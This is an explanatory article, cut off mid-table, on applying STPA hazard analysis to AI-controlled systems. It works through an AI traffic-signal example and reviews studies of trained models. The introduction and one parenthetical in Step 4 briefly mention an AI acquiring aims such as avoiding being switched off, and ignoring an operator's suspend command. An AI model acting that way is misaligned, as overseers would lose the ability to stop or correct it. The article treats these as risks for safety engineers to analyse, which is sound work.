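# Hazard analysis of AI-controlled systems with STPA, and the division of risks into programmed goals and side goals

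## What is STPA?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering that aims to identify how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it for complex, software-heavy systems. Analysts using older methods mostly look for parts that might break, whereas those using STPA look for commands between parts that could put the whole system in a dangerous state even when every part works. In outline, an analyst names the outcomes to avoid, maps which people and components give commands to which others, identifies the unsafe commands, and works out why each might occur.

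The map can include people, companies and computer programs, so it can also include an AI system. It is less obvious how to handle aims that an AI system acquires without anyone having given them, such as avoiding being switched off. One proposal, first applied in 2023 to an imagined AI road manager, divides the risks into harm to the objectives that people gave the system and all other risks. The proposal came from outside STPA, so combining the two requires some care with STPA's terms.

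### An accident in which nothing failed

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) recounts an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser that removed heat from the reaction. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it followed this instruction. By coincidence, the catalyst had just been added and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

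More reliable parts would not have helped, because every part, including the software, worked as specified. The instruction looks prudent on its own. It is dangerous only between adding the catalyst and increasing the cooling, and someone checking the gearbox, the program and the condenser separately has no particular reason to think about that interval. Leveson uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "system accident" for cases like this, where interactions between working components cause the harm.

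Such accidents are not new, but Leveson argues that software has made them more common. Engineers could test simpler electromechanical machines thoroughly enough to remove most design errors before use, so random breakdowns were the main concern. Software does not wear out. It usually contributes to an accident by doing what its developers intended when that is wrong for the situation. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, dates the change to the 1970s, when computers began to take over control and operators moved from running the plant directly to supervising the automation. She expects AI in process control to make all of these problems worse.

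### What the older methods assume

Discussions of STPA often refer to three older methods. One is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts divide a system into components and examine how each could fail and what would follow. FMEA is based on the assumptions that accidents start with a component failure and that a component behaves inside the system much as it does when studied in isolation.

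Fault tree analysis (FTA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from the accident and works back through the events that could cause it, connecting them with "and" and "or", and can then combine their probabilities to calculate the probability of the accident. This calculation assumes that the events are random, which is much more reasonable for a corroding tank than for a program or a person. Leveson criticizes the many fault trees that contain a box labeled "Software Fails", because a program that follows a bad requirement has not failed in any way that a failure rate could describe.

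A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), common in chemical plants, starts with possible deviations from the intended operation. A team of experts goes through the design and asks what would happen if, for example, a pipe carried no flow or a vessel reached a higher pressure than intended. According to Leveson's *An STPA Primer* (2013), the method still assumes that each event directly causes the next. A HAZOP team could well have asked what too little cooling water would do to the English reactor, but it would have been harder to notice that the computer's own fault rule, working as intended, could keep the water low.

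According to Leveson and Thomas (2018), all three methods treat an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next, which engineers can break by strengthening a link or putting a barrier between two events. Their STPA handbook explains that studying components separately and combining the results is valid only if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and form no feedback loops, and if it is enough to examine their interactions two at a time. They acknowledge that the electromechanical systems for which the older methods were used met these conditions, or nearly did. A computer that adjusts a reactor's cooling water in response to the reactor's behavior violates at least the condition about feedback loops.

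### STAMP, the model behind the method

Leveson proposed replacing the chain of events with STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of why accidents happen. STPA is a procedure for applying STAMP to a system before accidents happen, and a related procedure, CAST, applies it to accidents that have already occurred.

STAMP starts from the observation that safety is a property of whole systems. An engineer can state a valve's reliability, the probability that it will meet its specification over a given time and under given conditions, but can't say whether the valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to. In STAMP, safety arises from interactions, so keeping a system safe means keeping those interactions within limits called *safety constraints*, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft or a maximum pressure in a reactor. An accident happens when the system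 fails to enforce one of these constraints. The cause can be a broken part, a bad requirement, a misinformed operator or a manager who cut the maintenance budget. In her 2026 paper, Leveson measures risk by how effectively the controls can enforce the constraints, whereas conventional practice multiplies the probability of a failure by its severity.

Leveson and Thomas write that STAMP omits no cause of accidents and includes the chain-of-events model as a special case. This claim concerns what the model can describe, and does not guarantee that a team using STPA will find a given cause. Only comparisons of actual analyses can show how often teams find the causes.

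### The vocabulary, and one control loop

A *loss* is any outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Losses are usually deaths or injuries, but the handbook also includes failed missions, leaks of sensitive information and damaged reputations. The stakeholders list the losses, so the analysis cannot trace a danger back to an outcome they did not think to include.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas use a nuclear power plant to illustrate the difference between a hazard and a loss. Whether a release of radioactive material kills people depends partly on the wind and on how near they live. The plant's engineers cannot control those conditions, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. The definition also excludes states that the system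 needs in order to do its job, such as "aircraft in flight", even though they could end in a loss. "Brake failure" is not a hazard either, because it describes one component and is therefore a possible cause of a hazard. Listing it as a hazard would narrow the search for causes too early.

Analysts can derive a safety constraint by inverting a hazard. If the hazard is that aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, the constraint is that aircraft must stay at least that far apart. Another constraint can cover what happens if the first is violated, for instance that someone must detect the violation and steer the aircraft apart.

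A *controller* is a person, an organisation or a program that enforces limits on a process by giving commands. The process is called the *controlled process*, the commands are *control actions*, and the information that comes back is *feedback*. Each controller has a process model and a control algorithm. The *process model* is the controller's beliefs about the state of the process. In a person it is a mental picture, and in conventional software it may be only a few stored values. The *control algorithm* is how the controller chooses its next command, given those beliefs and its goals. A human operator might follow a written procedure or habit.

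In the English reactor, the computer is the controller, and the reactor with its condenser is the controlled process. The computer's control actions are adding catalyst and raising or lowering the flow of cooling water. Sensors around the plant supply the feedback. In normal operation the loop runs continuously. Sensor readings update the process model, the control algorithm chooses a setting, the valves move, and the next readings show the effect. On the day of the accident, the feedback indicated low oil, and the process model then included a fault in the plant. The control algorithm's only rule for faults was to leave every control as it was, so the computer did not command more cooling water when the reactor could not do without it. Every part of the loop worked as programmed, and the flaw was in the instructions given to the programmers.

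More often the problem is a wrong process model. Leveson's lecture slides, *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, describe a 2012 landing in Moscow in which the pilots and the software shared control of a Tupolev Tu-204. The software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, for as long as the aircraft was in the air. Because the touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not trip. The software's process model therefore still showed the aircraft as flying, and the software ignored the pilots' command for reverse thrust. The pilots knew they had landed and assumed that the reversers were deploying as usual. With little runway left, they called for high engine power to stop sooner, and the engines drove the aircraft forward into an embankment. Each controller acted reasonably given its own process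 model, but the two models did not match, and neither controller had the feedback needed to detect the mismatch.

Real systems stack such loops. In an airliner, the flight crew commands the automation, which commands the engines and control surfaces, while air traffic control gives instructions to the crew. The automation is thus both a controller and a controlled process. STPA draws these loops as a *control structure*, with authority at the top, commands running down and feedback running up. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow from one box to another means only that a channel for commands exists. The analysis has to examine, among other things, whether the lower component follows those commands.

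The people and organisations in the upper boxes matter as much as the machinery. Leveson (2026) analyses the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. During a restart, the operators increased the heat on a reactor that was already too hot. They believed, as the plant's designers did, that the ethylbenzene they were warming it with could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Management relied on the operators to stop if they saw anything strange, but gave them neither the training nor the readings to recognise it. The government's inspectors were short of resources and mainly checked that the right procedures existed on paper. The automatic protection system kept liquid out of the flare, as designed, but this also trapped the gas that was raising the pressure.

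### Who uses STPA, and which standards name it

Leveson writes in the same paper that the aviation, defence and car industries use STPA widely, while the process industry, where HAZOP is common, uses it less. Firm numbers are scarce. Her undated lecture slides put use in the car industry above 80% but don't explain what the percentage counts. They also report that 2,316 people from 73 countries registered for one year's STAMP workshop, though registrations are a better measure of interest than of use.

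SAE International, an engineering body that writes many of the technical standards for vehicles, has published two documents on STPA. The older began in February 2022 as guidance for cars, but its current edition, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), covers any industry. The newer one, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), fixes the terminology, the steps and the documents that an analysis must deliver, so that both sides know what is expected when a contract or regulator requires STPA. It also covers systems with no physical process and gives Google Maps as an example.

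The central document for automated driving is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448. It covers hazards caused by shortcomings in a vehicle's specification or performance, which are close to the kind STAMP was built to address. Alexander Ahlbrecht and colleagues write in *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* that the standard suggests STPA as a suitable technique, but that STPA was not made for this purpose and its terms need translating first. The 2022 edition is still in force, though ISO has had a revision at the working-draft stage since July 2026.

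MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) lists more than a dozen documents, covering civil aircraft, defence electronics, medical devices that must work together, and digital controls in nuclear plants. The entries vary widely in status. One is a full standard that explicitly mentions STPA for medical devices, another was a public draft for the nuclear industry, and the entry for ISO 21448 still cites the provisional version that the 2022 edition replaced.

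Regulators have been more cautious about STPA. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to analyse hazards both top down and bottom up, and says that the approach "may be based on" FMEA, fault tree analysis, STPA or any similar process. The European Commission (2026) amended the annex containing this provision in March 2026 and kept the option. A manufacturer can therefore win approval without STPA, and the wording presents STPA as a method to use alongside the older ones. VDA (2025), the German car industry's association, similarly gives STPA its own entry beside FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP in its catalogue of analysis methods.

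## How is an AI-controlled system analysed step by step?

An invented example shows how the four steps of STPA fit together. An AI system controls the signals at a city junction where a pedestrian crossing lies across the main road. It uses cameras to detect vehicles and pedestrians, and decides when drivers get a green light and for how long. A human operator in a control room oversees several such junctions and can suspend the AI at any of them. When the AI is suspended, the signals follow a fixed timetable that always leaves people enough time to finish crossing. The AI has no fixed crossing time to follow, because the city wants it to adapt every phase to what the cameras detect.

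The example leaves out the side street, and ambulances always come along the main road. A real analysis would cover every approach to the junction. It doesn't matter yet whether engineers wrote the AI's rules by hand or trained it on data, although a trained model makes some later questions harder to answer.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

Leveson and Thomas suggest finding the losses by asking what each group of stakeholders values and restating each value as something to lose. Pedestrians and drivers want to get through the junction unhurt, and the ambulance service wants to reach its patients in time. This gives two losses:

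- L-1: death or injury at the junction.
- L-2: harm to a patient because an ambulance arrives late.

Commuters and bus companies would probably ask the city to count long delays as a loss. The example leaves delays out, so the analysis will not treat keeping ordinary drivers at a red light for an hour as hazardous.

The city controls the signals, but not whether someone steps into the road or how ill a patient is. That leaves three hazards, each with the loss it could lead to:

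- H-1: Vehicles drive over the crossing while a pedestrian is on it (L-1).
- H-2: An ambulance has to wait at the junction (L-2).
- H-3: Drivers get a green light when the system neither has current information about the crossing nor has allowed time for people to leave it (L-1).

H-3 could be treated as only a cause of H-1. Listing it separately means that a green light based on old information counts as hazardous even if the crossing is empty. Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe" in the list, since the list should define what unsafe means for the system.

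Inverting H-1 gives the constraint that vehicles must not drive over the crossing while a pedestrian is on it. A constraint should not name a solution at this stage. If the city wrote "install a second camera", its engineers might never consider a better solution.

### Step 2: the control structure

The example has four levels, from the city authority down to the signals.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
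|---|---|---|
| City authority | Operating rules; permission to use the AI | Incident reports |
| Operator | Suspend; resume | Camera pictures; current state of the lights; alarms |
| AI system | Green for vehicles; red for vehicles | Camera data on vehicles and pedestrians; current state of the lights |
| Signals | Red or green light for drivers and pedestrians | None of their own; the cameras record how people respond |

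In this first draft of the design, the operator's suspend command goes to the AI software, which then switches the signals to the timetable.

When an approaching ambulance sends a radio request for a green light, the request counts as information for the AI, not as a command, even though the lights usually change in response. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from the ability to trigger a response. For example, a pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control react but has no authority over it. An analyst who confuses the two will seldom miss much, because a late request that isn't identified as a late command will come up in Step 4 as late information.

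Before examining any commands, the analyst can also work out what feedback each controller needs. The AI is responsible for keeping vehicles off an occupied crossing, so its process model has to include whether anyone is on the crossing, and the cameras have to supply that information. The operator is responsible for suspending the AI when it cannot control the junction safely, and so has to know when the AI's information is out of date. Nothing in the table provides that information, and a frozen picture of an empty crossing looks just like a live one, so the designers need to show the age of the data on the operator's screen.

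### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analyst now takes each command in turn and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action, shown here for "green for vehicles":

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The AI gives no green while an ambulance is approaching (H-2) |
| The controller gives the command | The AI gives green while a pedestrian is on the crossing (H-1) |
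| The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI gives green only after the ambulance has had to stop (H-2) |
| The controller stops the command too soon or applies it for too long | The AI keeps the light green after a pedestrian has stepped onto the crossing (H-1) |

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. If the designers replaced the continuous command with two momentary ones, "start green" and "end green", the analyst would record a light that stayed green too long as an "end green" that came too late. If a command includes a number, such as "green for 40 seconds", the analyst also considers whether the number could be too high or too low.

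Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. That claim covers the ways a command can be unsafe but not the contexts, which the analyst still has to find.

Considering duration can also expose a gap in Step 1. Suppose the AI ends a green light after two seconds. Cars that have just pulled away brake hard, and the cars behind run into them. None of the three hazards covers these collisions, which could injure people. Leveson and Thomas treat an important unsafe control action with no matching hazard as a sign that a hazard may be missing. The analyst would therefore return to Step 1 and add a fourth hazard, that vehicles do not keep a safe distance from one another.

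### The context table

It is easy to overlook a context when simply thinking of examples. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, offers a more systematic procedure. Thomas, who later wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, describes a hazardous control action with four elements (S, T, CA, C):

- S is the controller.
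- T is the type, either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the control action.
- C is the context, a combination of conditions such as "the train is moving" and "there is no emergency".

The conditions come from the hazards. At the junction, H-1 depends on whether a pedestrian is on the crossing, H-2 on whether an ambulance is approaching, and H-3 on whether the camera data are stale (too old to rely on). These three yes/no conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. The AI can give or withhold green in each, so there are 16 cases to judge.

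| Pedestrian on crossing? | Ambulance approaching? | Data stale? | Hazard if the AI gives green | Hazard if the AI withholds green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | None | None |
| No | No | Yes | H-3 | None |
| No | Yes | No | None | H-2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | H-3 | H-2 |
| Yes | No | No | H-1 | None |
| Yes | No | Yes | H-1, H-3 | None |
| Yes | Yes | No | H-1 | H-2 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | H-1, H-3 | H-2 |

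Ten of the 16 cases are hazardous, six for giving green and four for withholding it. STPA is a worst-case method, so a case counts as hazardous even though an ambulance driver might go through the red light or a pedestrian might jump out of the way. Leveson and Thomas do not let analysts drop an unsafe control action just because a safeguard might prevent the harm.

The analyst then writes up the hazardous cases in a standard form with five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and the link to the hazards. Slashes separate the parts here:

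- UCA-1: The AI system / provides / green for vehicles / while a pedestrian is on the crossing / (H-1).
- UCA-2: The AI system / does not provide / green for vehicles / while an ambulance is approaching / (H-2).

Each of these sentences covers four rows of the table. Leveson and Thomas warn against two common mistakes in writing them. One is to state the outcome instead of the context, as in "provides green, resulting in a collision", which gives the engineers no condition to design against. The other is to describe what the controller believes, as in "provides green when it wrongly believes the crossing is empty". A wrong belief is a possible cause, so it belongs in Step 4. "The data are stale" is allowed because the age of the data is a fact about the system, whether or not the AI detects it.

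Inverting an unsafe control action gives a constraint on the controller. UCA-1 becomes the constraint that the AI must not give a green light while a pedestrian is on the crossing, and UCA-2 becomes the constraint that it must give a green light while an ambulance is approaching. The AI cannot obey both constraints when a pedestrian is crossing and an ambulance is approaching.

Thomas provides a way to detect such conflicts automatically. Let HP(H, S, CA, C) be true if controller S causes hazard H by giving command CA in context C, and let HNP(H, S, CA, C) be true if S causes H by withholding it. Let R(S, CA, C) stand for the behavior the engineers want, true where S should give the command and false where it should not. Two rules must then hold for every hazard and every context:

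- HP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ ¬R(S, CA, C). If giving the command causes a hazard, the controller must not give it.
- HNP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ R(S, CA, C). If withholding the command causes a hazard, the controller must give it.

If both HP and HNP are true in the same context, no R can satisfy the rules, and a program can flag the context for the engineers. At the junction this happens in three of the eight contexts: an ambulance approaching while a pedestrian is crossing, an ambulance approaching while the data are stale, and all three conditions together. Of the other five contexts, the rules require a green light in one and forbid it in three. In the last, with no pedestrian, no ambulance and current data, the AI is free to give green or not. Only in that context can it adapt this command to traffic as the city wants.

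A program can find the conflicts but cannot resolve them. In Thomas's example, a train catches fire while moving, so opening the doors and keeping them shut are both dangerous. One possible solution is to let passengers escape into the neighbouring cars, which is outside the door controller's control. At the junction, the city might give the pedestrian precedence and have ambulances transmit their position a minute before they arrive, so that the AI can clear the crossing in time. If the data are stale, the signals could switch to the timetable, which would give the ambulance a green light after a short, known wait. Both changes alter the control structure, so the analyst has to go back to Step 2 and update it.

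### How the table grows

Each additional yes/no condition doubles the table. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ contexts and 2ⁿ⁺¹ cases of giving or withholding a single command:

| Yes/no conditions | Contexts | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 |

At one minute per case, analysing one command from one controller would take about 34 hours with ten conditions and almost four years of non-stop work with twenty. Conditions with more than two values make the table grow faster. If the camera data can be current, stale or missing, the junction has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 contexts and 24 cases. Timing and duration add up to four further questions per context (too early, too late, stopped too soon, applied too long), though many of the answers repeat what the table already shows. For instance, giving green too early for a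 pedestrian to get clear is the same as giving it while a pedestrian is on the crossing.

Analysts can shrink the table by merging rows in which a condition makes no difference. Thomas fits the eight contexts for opening a train's doors into four rows, because opening them on a moving train is hazardous wherever the train is and whether or not there is an emergency. The 16 cases at the junction reduce to five rules:

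- Giving green is hazardous if a pedestrian is on the crossing.
- Giving green is hazardous if the crossing is empty but the data are stale.
- Giving green is not hazardous if the crossing is empty and the data are current.
- Withholding green is hazardous if an ambulance is approaching.
- Withholding green is not hazardous if no ambulance is approaching.

It also helps to choose broad conditions. "Emergency" can stand for fire, smoke and toxic gas if all three call for the same command.

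A computer can generate the full list of combinations from the hazards, the controllers, their commands and the possible values of each condition. Thomas writes that the engineers' remaining work is "essentially a trimming exercise", in which they remove the harmless combinations and never need to add any. This holds only for the conditions they supplied. H-1 mentions pedestrians but not cyclists, so the program will never list "green while a cyclist is on the crossing".

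### Step 4: loss scenarios and requirements

The analyst now knows which commands to prevent and uses loss scenarios to explain why the AI would give them. Leveson and Thomas distinguish scenarios that explain an unsafe control action from those in which a controller gives a safe command but the system does not carry it out properly.

An unsafe control action can have four general causes: a physical failure of the controller, a flawed control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, and a wrong process model. Two of these could easily lead the AI to give a green light while a pedestrian is on the crossing.

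In the first example, the control algorithm is flawed. When an ambulance requests a green light, the AI stops pedestrians from starting to cross, waits three seconds and gives drivers a green light without checking the cameras again. Someone who walks slowly is still in the road, even though every sensor has worked and the AI has followed its rule.

The next scenario involves a wrong process model. During the evening rush hour, the network is overloaded and the pictures reach the AI four seconds late. They carry no time stamp, so the AI treats them as current. The latest picture shows an empty crossing, but a pedestrian has stepped onto it since. Leveson and Thomas insist that a scenario of this sort also explain why the information was wrong, because engineers cannot prevent a delay whose cause they don't know. They also warn against replacing scenarios with a list of single factors such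 as "camera delay". Such a list would be little more than an FMEA, and it can hide combinations like this one, where the late pictures are dangerous because they have no time stamps.

Safe commands can go wrong on the way to the controlled process or in the process itself. In one scenario, a pedestrian steps out and the AI correctly commands red for vehicles, but its connection to the signals has just failed and the light stays green. In another, the light turns red in good time and pedestrians start to cross, but a van slides on the ice and cannot stop. The operator's commands need the same treatment. Suppose the operator notices that something is wrong and presses "suspend", but the AI software has frozen. Since that same software has to carry out the command, nothing happens. (An AI system with aims of its own might also have a motive to ignore the command, which is a separate problem.)

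Each scenario leads to at least one requirement:

| Loss scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| After an ambulance's request, the AI gives green without checking the crossing again | The AI must confirm that the crossing is empty immediately before every green for vehicles |
| Late pictures without time stamps make an occupied crossing look empty | The cameras must time-stamp every picture, and the signals must switch to the timetable if the newest picture is more than one second old |
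| The signals do not receive the AI's command to turn red | The signals must switch to the timetable on their own if they lose contact with the AI |
| A van slides over the crossing on ice | In icy weather, the signals must leave a longer gap between red for vehicles and green for pedestrians |
| The AI software freezes and does not carry out the suspend command | The suspend command must go directly to the signals, and the signals must confirm it to the operator |

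The one-second limit is only an illustration. In their examples, Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" for numbers that engineers still have to determine. The requirement about the suspend command changes the control structure again by giving the operator a path to the signals that bypasses the AI.

The same steps apply to people. One unsafe control action for the operator is not suspending the AI while the data are stale. Even after the designers add an alarm for stale data, this could happen if the city's operating rules do not require the operator to suspend the AI when the alarm goes off. In a similar example from Leveson and Thomas, a flight crew leaves a faulty brake controller on because switching it off is not part of their procedures. The remedy is then a better rule from the level above, and telling the operator to pay more attention would achieve little.

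To include deliberate attacks, the analyst also asks how an adversary could cause each scenario. For example, someone with a radio transmitter might fake an ambulance's request.

Because the analyst records every link, the engineers can trace each requirement back through a scenario and an unsafe control action to a hazard and a loss. If the city later replaces the cameras, the engineers can look up which requirements depended on the old ones and redo only that part of the analysis.

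### Building scenarios from the top down

Step 3 gives analysts a sentence template and a table to fill in. For Step 4, they had a diagram of the control loop annotated with things that can go wrong, and they worked backwards from each unsafe control action to find its causes. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) quotes a user's complaint that, compared with Step 3, "the scenario process feels ad-hoc". Beginners could get stuck, the same scenario could appear many times in slightly different words, and reviewers had no clear way to see what was missing.

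Thomas's newer method starts with a few broad scenarios that together cover the whole loop. There are four classes, and the analyst can write the broad scenario for each one almost mechanically from the unsafe control action:

| Class | UCA-1: green while a pedestrian is on the crossing | UCA-2: no green while an ambulance is approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behavior | The cameras correctly show the pedestrian, but the AI gives green | The AI receives the ambulance's request, but does not give green |
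| Unsafe feedback | A pedestrian is on the crossing, but the cameras do not show it | An ambulance is approaching, but the AI receives no request |
| Unsafe control path | The AI does not give green, but the signals receive a command for green | The AI gives green, but the signals do not receive the command |
| Unsafe process behavior | The signals receive no command for green, but vehicles drive over the crossing anyway | The signals receive the command, but the light does not turn green |

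Unsafe controller behavior and unsafe feedback explain why a controller gives an unsafe command. Problems in the control path and the process explain why the system does not carry out a safe command. These four classes divide each of the handbook's two kinds of scenario in two. Each cell of the table gives the input and output of one part of the loop, so the analyst can ask the people who know that part a narrow question.

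The analyst then writes the broad scenarios, looks for broad solutions, refines the scenarios and looks for more specific solutions. A shorter tutorial, Thomas (2024), *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, recommends refining a scenario only if the team has not found a solution at the broader level, which can save a lot of work. For example, if the signals accept only recent commands that carry the AI's digital signature, the engineers have dealt with both forged messages and old commands stuck in the network, and may not need a separate scenario for each.

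To refine a scenario, a team can ask its experts what could cause it. In one project that Thomas describes, this took less than 15 minutes per question. For unsafe controller behavior, a team can also use a more rigorous method and go through the parts of a generic controller one by one: its responsibilities, control algorithm, process model, interpretation of incoming information, current mode and other inputs. Responsibilities may be fixed in the design, assigned during operation, or developed by the controller itself.

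Thomas demonstrates the method on NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and shook the sensors in its footpads. The sensors briefly signalled a touchdown, the computer shut down the engines as specified, and the lander hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. The unsafe control action is that the thruster controller disables the thrusters while the lander is in the air.

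For the unsafe controller behavior class, the analyst supposes that the sensors correctly show the lander in the air but the controller shuts down the engines anyway. An obvious solution is to require the software to block the shutdown unless the sensors currently indicate a landing. The real software lacked this requirement, which contributed to the crash. A safety assessment based on fault trees and failure modes had missed the omission.

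For the unsafe feedback class, the analyst supposes that the sensors report a touchdown in mid-air although none is broken. A working sensor reports a touchdown when vibration exceeds a certain level, so the analyst asks the experts what could shake the footpads during the descent. They might mention the unfolding legs or the jolt of the parachute. The software could then ignore touchdown signals until late in the descent, or filter out very brief ones.

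The same reasoning applies at the junction. Suppose the camera system is working as designed but reports an empty crossing while a pedestrian is on it. The analyst needs to find out which images lead to that report. If the system was designed to treat anything motionless for ten seconds as background, it can miss a person who has fallen and cannot get up.

The lander is a favourable test case because everyone knows what went wrong. Better evidence comes from the 14 applications that Thomas lists from 2016 to 2024, in nuclear power, spacecraft, aircraft, cars and software, including work with Google. He reports that in every one, the method found critical scenarios that people had overlooked. Some were catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had passed certification and were about to enter service. However, Thomas is reporting on a method he developed, and a second look at a complex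 system often reveals something new whatever the method. He acknowledges that the additional rules take longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether an analysis takes longer to perform.

The four classes ensure that a team looks at every part of the loop, but the team must identify the causes within each part itself. In the junction example, it would identify the fallen-pedestrian scenario only if someone taking part knew about the ten-second rule.

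## What changes when the controller is a trained model?

The junction example did not specify whether engineers had written the AI's rules by hand or trained it on data. Much of the analysis is the same either way. A green light while a pedestrian is on the crossing is hazardous whatever produces it, so analysts can carry out Steps 1 and 3 without looking inside the AI.

Step 4 does need one. In the ambulance scenario, the analyst found the flaw by reading the AI's rule, with its fixed wait of three seconds. A neural network trained to run the junction has no such rule to read, only a great many numerical weights. The analyst can see the network give green too soon, but cannot look up why or in which other contexts it will do so again. Gomola and Utne (2024), in *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, want analysts to model software as a white box, with its inner workings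 visible. They write that this is possible for most ship software but only to a limited extent for neural networks. Their own case study, a ferry's navigation system, uses conventional software.

### What an analyst can no longer read

Reinforcement learning, a common way of training controllers, shows where the difficulty comes from. Developers write a reward, which is a number that scores each step, and a training program searches for the policy (the rule for turning observations into actions) that earns the most. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, give the standard formula:

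π* = argmax over π of E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

Here π is a policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The developers choose the reward and the discount, and the search finds the policy π*, which in STPA's terms contains the control algorithm.

The same search also produces the process model, which usually has no separate place in the network. If the trained network gives green while someone is crossing, it may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or it may have detected the pedestrian and given green anyway. These causes have different remedies, and an engineer could tell them apart by reading conventional code. Thomas's four broad classes of scenario are easier to apply to a trained network because they refer only to each part's inputs and outputs. A team can write and test a scenario such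 as "The cameras correctly show the pedestrian, but the AI gives green" for any controller, but has difficulty when it tries to refine that scenario.

Retraining can also change both the control algorithm and the process model without changing any box or arrow in the control structure. The hazard analysis may then be invalid even though the diagram is still accurate.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys earlier applications of STPA to these systems. It traces such failures to root causes in the model's architecture, training or data, and argues that observing failures in operation cannot fully reveal those causes. Every study it surveyed treated a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis. To address this, it proposes DeepSTPA, which extends the analysis into the component, and demonstrates the method on automatic emergency braking.

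Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI systems are less novel and easier to assess than people assume, because safety is a property of the whole system, as in STAMP, and a good benchmark score describes only one component. This is a strong reason to keep STPA's first three steps. It helps less with the fourth, and Kroll and colleagues themselves observe that a large model combines a vast number of components, inputs and human choices in what looks like a single part.

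### Controller and controlled process

An analyst who cannot read a controller can still examine how people made it. Kroll and colleagues describe how American health-care providers used a model to decide which patients should get extra care. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, the model underestimated Black patients' needs. As at the English reactor, the software did what its developers had asked, but they had asked for the wrong thing. In STPA's terms, the developers were a controller, the model was their controlled process, and their choice to have it predict costs was an unsafe control action.

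The AI at the junction therefore appears in at least three loops:

| Loop | Controller | Commands | Controlled process | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | AI system | Green or red for vehicles | Signals and traffic | Camera data |
| Supervision | Operator | Suspend; resume | AI system | Alarms; current state of the lights |
| Training | Developers | Training data; reward; release of a new version | AI system | Test results; incident reports |

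The four types of unsafe control action also apply to the training loop. One entry might read "the developers / provide / a retrained model / when nobody has repeated the tests with stationary pedestrians / (H-1)."

In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) drew control loops for a language-processing system at the Aerospace Corporation, which advises on American space programmes. The system searches managers' weekly reports for risks that could affect several customers. In the loop for tuning, the model's developer is the controller, the tuning criteria are the command and the training results are the feedback. The developer's process model is their belief about the AI's current false-alarm rate. If that belief is wrong, the developer may stop tuning too early.

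Crombie and Byrne used 13 control structures to derive 69 scenarios that could lead to unsafe control actions. The subtotals on their slides add up to 83, so some scenarios may fall under two headings. They found another 86 scenarios in which the command was sound but something went wrong afterwards. Many of their hundred or more remedies concern the organisation, such as peer review during development and careful requirements for tuning. The slides do not compare the scenarios or remedies with incidents.

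*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) treats a change of model as a command in its own right. Its example is an assistant that recommends hiking trails by combining a language model with a trail database. Data scientists can upgrade the model too early, before anyone has checked how the new version works with the database, or so late that users get poor answers for months.

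Hong and colleagues also used a language model to speed up the analysis. It helped produce 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50, though Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than ten. Some of the 50 are useful, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions, but "System lacks a centralized dashboard" names a missing solution, which Step 1 is supposed to avoid. Hong and colleagues were writing a position paper and did not check the list against anything that had happened to hikers or developers.

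### Three case studies and a guideline

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three kinds of machine learning and presents a guideline based on that work, called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). For each case, it draws three system boundaries, covering stages such as preparing data, building the model and using it, for a total of nine control diagrams.

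| Case | Type of model | Who makes the final decision | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
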